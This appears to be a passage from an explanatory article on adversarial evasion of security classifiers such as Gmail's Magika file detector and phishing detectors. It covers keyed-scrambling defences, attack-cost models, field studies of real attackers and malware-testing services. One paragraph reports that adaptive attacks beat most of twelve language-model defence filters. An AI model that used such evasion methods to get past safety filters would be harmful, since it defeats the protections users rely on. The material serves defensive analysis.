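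One remedy was to stop using the public model, which would force attackers to work with substitute models. Retraining Magika from a different random start cut the attack's success rate to 35% for 10 changed bytes, but an attacker could recover most of the loss by training more substitutes. Adversarial training failed once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when it covered 10-byte changes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. Nasr and colleagues rejected adversarial training partly because even a small drop in accuracy would affect millions of users.

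The defence they chose scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method, because more rounds made the files too hard for the classifier to recognise. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

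The fall from 90% to 20% is not a like-for-like comparison, because the first attacker knew the model's parameters and the second did not. An attacker who obtained the new parameters and key, or who could send Gmail a very large number of test files, could still succeed. The researchers acknowledge both limits. They aimed to make attacks hard enough that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

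In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language-model defences, including several filters. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Limits on real attackers

These tests assume skilled attackers with plenty of time. Union accuracy assumes even more, since it counts an input as a failure if any alteration of any listed type would fool the classifier. This may overstate the danger, because real attackers can't try everything.

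One limit is that failed attempts have consequences, such as account bans. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries and $c_0$ is the small cost of each one. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number the classifier flags as bad, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of being caught.

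At least half the queries made by the standard label-only attacks tested would have been flagged. RayS, the most efficient of these attacks, needed a median of 328 queries per ImageNet picture, and 244 of them returned the label the attacker wanted to avoid. If the attacker had to buy a new account after each of those 244 queries, at a hypothetical price of $1, fooling the classifier on one picture would cost $244.

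Debenedetti and colleagues designed a quieter version of RayS that makes 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries, which would bring the price down to roughly $100 to $115. They used it to evade a commercial detector of indecent images, so query limits don't always protect a real service. But *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that some quiet attacks make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged, and the unflagged queries cost money too. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial cloud services work less well than research papers suggest.

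An altered input must also still serve the attacker's purpose. Malware has to run, and a phishing page, which imitates a trusted website to steal passwords, has to fool a person. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a security company's detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. The most convincing pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised some of the others. A detector's error rate therefore overstates the harm if many of the pages it misses wouldn't fool anyone.

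### What real attackers do

The best-known evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from universities and security companies. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which an attacker had used gradients to fool a classifier. They then examined phishing pages that were hard for one company's detector to classify. In July 2022 alone, the company left about 9,000 such pages for human analysts to check.

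Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a smaller sample closely and found easy tricks that phishers have used for decades. They also looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who is short of time might prefer the third-placed team's method, so the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

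Real systems also give attackers less information than most experiments do. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, each combining machine learning with other methods, and the first layers were meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The detector did not respond immediately, so a spammer would have found it hard to tell which change had affected the result.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, and argues that simple changes made blindly, without any queries, are more practical. But this lack of evidence doesn't show that gradient attacks don't happen, since a successful attacker has no reason to publish their method. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say that real attackers may use gradients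 without anyone being able to prove it.

The most detailed recent data come from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, then examined 6,000 of the pages the detectors missed. For the four detectors that look for the logos of known companies, between 35% and 76% of the misses involved a visible difference from the genuine page. There were 19 kinds of difference, including missing logos, new colours, different backgrounds and extra text.

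Some of these differences were probably accidental. Outdated logos accounted for 19.4% of the misses of one detector, Phishpedia, and phishers may have copied old pages. Other pages had logos that looked genuine but scored just below the detector's threshold, which Ji and colleagues think could be a sign of deliberate tuning. That evidence is weak, because every missed page scores below the threshold, and near misses are common without tuning.

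They also altered the logos on the login pages of 110 well-known brands and paired the pages with misspelt web addresses. The table shows the share of these imitation pages that two of the detectors caught.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Noise from projected gradient descent | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Upper or lower case swapped | 35.6% | 11.1% |
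| New colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Logo removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Changes that anyone could make with an image editor weakened these detectors far more than optimised noise did. Stronger noise might have narrowed the gap, and a phishing page without a logo may fool fewer people. Even so, a phisher facing these detectors would have had little reason to use a gradient-based attack.

The evidence supports only part of the objection to union accuracy. Real attackers don't seem to search exhaustively within one attack type, so tests that assume they do can exaggerate the threat. But phishing pages vary in many simple ways, and a detector has to cope with all of them. So union accuracy over a broad list of easy, realistic changes is more informative for an operator than robust accuracy under an exhaustive search for faint noise.

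### Automation and reuse

An attacker who can't experiment on the target may be able to experiment elsewhere. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down a group of services that helped criminals keep malware undetected. The operation seized four domains and their server, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. Some services sold "crypting", which uses software to disguise malware from antivirus programs. Dutch police told The Record that crypting was an "essential step in deploying malware".

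One of the sites, AVCheck, let customers test a file against many antivirus programs before using it. Li and Li had done much the same with VirusTotal, but AVCheck's customers could do so without raising alarms, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. Such a service largely removes the limit on queries for products that an attacker can buy and run privately. It is less help against a classifier that exists only on the defender's servers, such as Gmail's new version of Magika.

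These services also show that one skilled group can build a tool and sell it to many attackers who couldn't have built it themselves. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than optimising one altered input. AI agents will probably make building such tools cheaper, since they can already write and improve attack algorithms.

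Attackers can also continue elsewhere when a defence works. LayerX, a browser security company, followed a campaign of web pages that frightened people with false security warnings. After Microsoft and other browser makers added protection, LayerX saw attacks on Windows users fall by 90%, and the campaign turned to Mac users. This is one company's account of one campaign, and the attackers changed their target rather than their attack type.

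### What closing one attack type achieves

A defence that closes the cheapest attack type raises the attacker's cost only up to that of the next cheapest. Suppose attack type $i$ needs a tool that costs $F_i$ to build and produces $N$ successes before it stops working. If each try costs $c_i$ and succeeds with probability $p_i$, the attacker needs $1/p_i$ tries per success on average. An attacker who picks the cheapest type pays

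$$\min_i \left(\frac{F_i}{N} + \frac{c_i}{p_i}\right)$$

for each success. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Attack type | Cost of tool | Cost per try | Success rate | Cost per success, 100 successes | Cost per success, 10,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple disguise | $0 | $2 | 50% | $4 | $4 |
| Imitating harmless files | $0 | $3 | 30% | $10 | $10 |
| Automated search | $20,000 | $1 | 50% | $202 | $4 |

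The first example is a small attacker who expects 100 successes and uses the simple disguise, which costs $4 per success. A new defence cuts the disguise's success rate from 50% to 1%, raising that cost to $200. The attacker then switches to imitating harmless files, so they pay only $10 per success, although a test of the disguise alone would show a fiftyfold improvement. The defence makes them give up if each success is worth $8 to them, but not if it is worth $50.

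If the defender also cuts the success rate of imitation to 1%, the cost of imitation rises to $300, and the small attacker's cheapest option is again the simple disguise, at $200. The second defence raises their cost by $190 and the first by only $6, although each nearly eliminates one attack type. The order also matters, because defending against the automated search first would have left the small attacker's cost at $4.

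By contrast, a large criminal service that expects 10,000 successes pays $4 per success for the automated search, the same as for the simple disguise, so neither of the two defences raises its costs. The defender can limit how often the service reuses the search tool by updating the classifier quickly. If the tool stops working after 500 successes, the automated search costs $20{,}000/500 + 2 = 42$ dollars per success. This helps only if the defender also blocks the cheaper types, because otherwise the service can go back to them.

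An operator can use estimates like these to decide which attack types to include in the union. It makes sense to leave out expensive attacks if the attackers are spammers who earn a few cents per message. But an intruder who wants to get into one particular company may be willing to pay $20,000 for a single success, so that company's test should include even the most expensive attack type in the table.
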